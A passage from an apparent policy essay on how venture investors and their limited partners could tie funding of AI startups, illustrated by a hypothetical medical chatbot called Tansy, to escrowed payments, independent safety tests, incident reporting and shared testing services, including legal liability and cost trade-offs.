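| Fails, then passes in month 8 | $1.67 million | 10 months |
| Fails again in month 8 | $1.07 million | 6.4 months |

Suspending payments, as in the last row, leaves a company with less money to fix a dangerous product and gives its founders a stronger reason to hurry. The bar association's task force would keep suspension as a last resort, partly because withdrawing can make the harm worse.

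After a second failure, it would be better to switch off the dangerous feature and leave the money in escrow than to withhold all of it. Withholding it might punish the founders more, but it wouldn't help a user with chest pain. Tansy could answer every possible emergency with a fixed message to call an ambulance, and draw on the $600,000 only for repairs and another test. Users would be safer immediately, and the founders could still get the rest of the money.

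Passing a safety test in month six is weak evidence of safety in month nine if the supplier has changed the model since. The investor would still want a covenant requiring tests before each release and a right to be told about incidents.

The hardest problem is that the investor may not want to enforce the condition. Suppose Tansy fails its test in a month when its revenue has doubled. The founders want the $600,000, the investor wants Tansy to grow before a rival does, and they can agree to waive the condition. The users, who have the most to lose, have no say because they did not sign the contract. An escrow agent who acts only on the tester's report makes it harder to waive the condition quietly, but the company and the investor can usually agree to change the agent's instructions.

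### What limited partners could demand

The fund's limited partners, for example, could object to a waiver. As a condition of their own investment, they could ask the fund to require incident reporting and testing in every deal it leads and to tell them whenever it waives a test.

Some investors are interested in safety. Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, reports a survey in which 75% of limited partners considered failure to address the harmful side effects of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk, and 88% wanted due diligence questions on the subject for venture funds. Only 19% thought they had enough expertise to develop their own approach. The project talked with more than 50 institutions, but all these percentages are consistent with a survey of just 16 people, so they should be read with caution.

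One European state investor told researchers that "we simply don't really understand yet what good looks like". ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that limited partners tend to rely on venture managers' knowledge of AI and recognise that they can't evaluate those managers properly. But few venture investors in the Reframe Venture survey rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good.

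PRI has a questionnaire that limited partners can send to venture funds. PRI recommends judging the answers in light of the fund's size, its stage and how much influence it has over its companies. That is reasonable, but funds will probably answer a general questionnaire vaguely. If limited partners asked how many of a fund's companies ran a safety test last quarter and how many failed, the fund would find it harder to answer with a policy document.

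Some fund managers also worry that they aren't allowed to turn down a profitable company over a harm that won't cost the fund anything. Dotan and Pandian give the example of a social media company whose product could addict its users. They suggest that managers tell limited partners, when raising a fund, how much they will consider AI ethics. Limited partners also have the most influence at this stage, because once they commit their money, they have no control over individual deals.

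Limited partners have little financial interest in using that influence. Aran and Packin note that Sequoia's fund lost $150 million on FTX but gained roughly $7.5 billion on other companies. They argue that limited partners often accept, and even prefer, contracts that don't hold fund managers responsible for poor checks, because the managers can then move faster. An institution that has agreed to weak checks for fraud, where its own money is at stake, seems unlikely to insist on strict terms for users' safety unless its members or the public demand it.

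### Can anyone sue the investor?

Limited partners who feel let down by their fund will find it hard to win in court. Fund contracts typically excuse honest mistakes of judgment, and courts usually uphold such terms between sophisticated parties. Limited partners have a better case if the fund promised specific checks it never intended to do, but venture funds rarely promise any.

Outsiders have an even harder time. An outsider who accuses an investor of helping a startup commit fraud generally has to prove that the investor knew about the fraud and gave substantial help, and a failure to look isn't enough. If the investor publicly praised the startup without checking the facts, the outsider might instead sue for negligent misrepresentation. But courts usually require a special relationship between the investor and the outsider, and treat vague enthusiasm as sales talk that isn't grounds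 for a suit.

The FTX cases are testing these limits. In February 2023, customers brought a class action against Sequoia, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm, three of the exchange's investors. They claim the firms lent FTX credibility through their investments and endorsements, and either knew about its problems or should have. When Aran and Packin's article came out in October 2025, courts had not settled whether the investors were liable. Also pending was a case over the failed startup Vesttoo, in which the partners of a venture firm are accused of misrepresenting and mishandling the investment.

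Investors who control a company face more legal risk. In a kickback case against an American pharmacy, the Justice Department argued that the private equity fund that owned it was also responsible, because the fund had substantial control over the pharmacy's operations, including compliance. The fund, the pharmacy and two executives settled for $21.36 million in 2019. Venture investors usually own a minority of each company, so the case doesn't apply directly to Tansy.

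These rules could discourage the conditions that would help users most. Receiving incident reports gives an investor more knowledge, and being able to order a feature turned off gives it more control, both of which make the investor easier to sue. The bar association's model clauses try to reduce this risk by stating that the investor has no authority over how the company implements safety measures. A lawyer might therefore advise an investor to ask for a safety policy but avoid seeing the test results.

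More liability could be useful if courts imposed it on investors who learn of a serious danger and press the founders to carry on, but holding investors liable merely for asking to see the tests would do harm.

### Guidance and a voluntary code

As a partial solution, Aran and Packin want the SEC to publish non-binding guidance on reasonable due diligence, with a "safe harbor" that would give some legal protection to investors who follow it. The guidance would vary with a startup's size, sector and risk. Industry bodies could turn it into a voluntary code that funds formally adopt, as listed companies do with codes of corporate governance.

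Their main reason is that investors compete for deals, so an investor who asks hard questions when others don't is at a disadvantage. With a common code, that investor could show founders that they should expect the same questions from everyone. The American venture capital association already says that its members will do "reasonable and appropriate due diligence", so a code would mostly need to define what this means.

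For larger deals and sensitive sectors, they would also recommend an independent audit. The sector matters more than the deal size here, because a threshold of, say, $20 million would miss Tansy's seed round, even though the chatbot already gives medical advice to the public.

Aran and Packin are mainly concerned with fraud, and an auditor who verifies bank balances won't discover what Tansy says about chest pain. A code for AI startups would need its own section on testing. A short one could have investors ask how the product could seriously hurt someone, look at dated test results, and agree on who gets a call when something goes wrong.

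They don't propose making any of this compulsory, because detailed legal requirements could turn into form-filling and might push investors away from unusual founders and unproven science. They also cite Germany's Neuer Markt, an exchange for young companies that imposed rules like those for large public companies and still suffered widespread fraud before it collapsed. They use the phrase "the price of innovation" for the view that some failures are acceptable in a system that produces enormous successes.

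This view is more persuasive when the people who could be harmed agreed to take the risk. Sequoia could afford to lose $150 million on FTX and knew that some of its investments would fail, but a patient who follows Tansy's advice hasn't agreed to a comparable risk. The argument is stronger against rules for every startup than against a $12,500 test for one whose product could kill someone.

### Would founders simply go elsewhere?

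Founders might avoid investors who attach safety conditions. A founder with two offers at the same price will probably take the one that doesn't require a safety test, and the jokes about RIL's signatories suggest that some founders see even a vague pledge as a warning. More attractive companies can refuse conditions more easily, so the conditions could end up applying mostly to startups with few other options, while the fastest-growing ones reach the most users untested.

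But investors can pay for the conditions they attach by accepting a smaller stake. If Tansy sells 18% of itself for $3 million, an investor who accepted 17.7% instead would give up $50,000 worth of shares, more than the cost of the first set of safety tests. Entrepreneurs also accept lower valuations from venture firms with good reputations, according to research by David Hsu that Aran and Packin cite. The best-known firms could therefore probably insist on a test and lose few deals, so competition is a weak excuse for not requiring one.

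A condition that applies after signing also lets the investor close the deal quickly, which avoids the worst problem with longer checks before signing.

Some funds prefer to back careful companies rather than try to change careless ones. Aaron Rosenberg of Radical Ventures told Hemmadi that startups that welcome a discussion of risks are "all the more attractive to us". Such funds could increase the share of careful companies that survive, even if no company changes its behaviour. In the earlier example, 30 careful and 40 careless startups raised a Series A. If a specialist fund backed ten of the careful startups that failed to raise one, careful companies would again make up half of the survivors.

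If investors coordinated, startups would find it harder to avoid safety conditions by switching investors. Project Liberty Institute and its partners have engaged more than 200 venture funds in their work on responsible AI, according to Fehlinger. Persuading those funds to refuse to fund untested systems would be much harder than getting them to attend a workshop, and competition law may limit what rival funds can agree on. A common test is a more realistic aim. Each fund could decide whether to require it, and founders would know what to expect.

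### Gamed tests and unskilled judges

Once $600,000 depends on a test of 300 emergency messages, Tansy's engineers will work on emergencies, as intended. But they may neglect everything outside the test, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. They could also make the chatbot tell anyone with a headache to call an ambulance. It would then pass easily, but it would frighten users and waste paramedics' time.

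The tester can prevent some of this by adding 100 harmless messages and allowing only a limited number of false alarms, and can check the monitoring and the off switch as in the week-long review. No test will cover everything, and a determined company may still deceive the tester. Delve's clients allegedly obtained their reports without much testing, which is a good reason for the investor, rather than the startup, to pay the tester.

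Conditions could also favor rich companies. The $12,500 test costs 0.4% of Tansy's round but 2.5% of the $500,000 that Y Combinator invests in a startup. A large company that funds a competing health chatbot from its profits needs no venture investor, so it avoids the condition. Requiring the test from every startup would burden small companies for little benefit and might help the large company win.

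Investors can avoid most of this cost by asking for the test only when a product could cause serious harm. If 20 of a fund's 100 startups fall into that group, testing them costs $250,000 instead of $1.25 million. The large competitor would still not have to run the test. Only a law or customer demand that applies to the product, whoever makes it, would treat both companies alike.

Most investors don't have the skill to judge a medical chatbot, and most never will, but they could hire someone to test it, as they hire lawyers to check who owns a company's patents. If 40 funds each paid $25,000 a year into a shared testing service, it could run 80 tests a year. The model clauses would also reduce duplicate testing, because they require an investor to accept a recent audit that the company did for someone else if it meets the investor's minimum standards. Five investors who each ordered a separate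 test of Tansy would spend a total of $62,500 to learn roughly what they could learn from one $12,500 test.

Sharing a test brings back the danger of investors relying on each other, because one tester's mistake would mislead all of them. The service could reduce this danger by giving every investor the 300 messages and replies as well as the verdict. An investor could then ask a second clinician to mark 50 of the replies, which would take about five hours and cost about $750.
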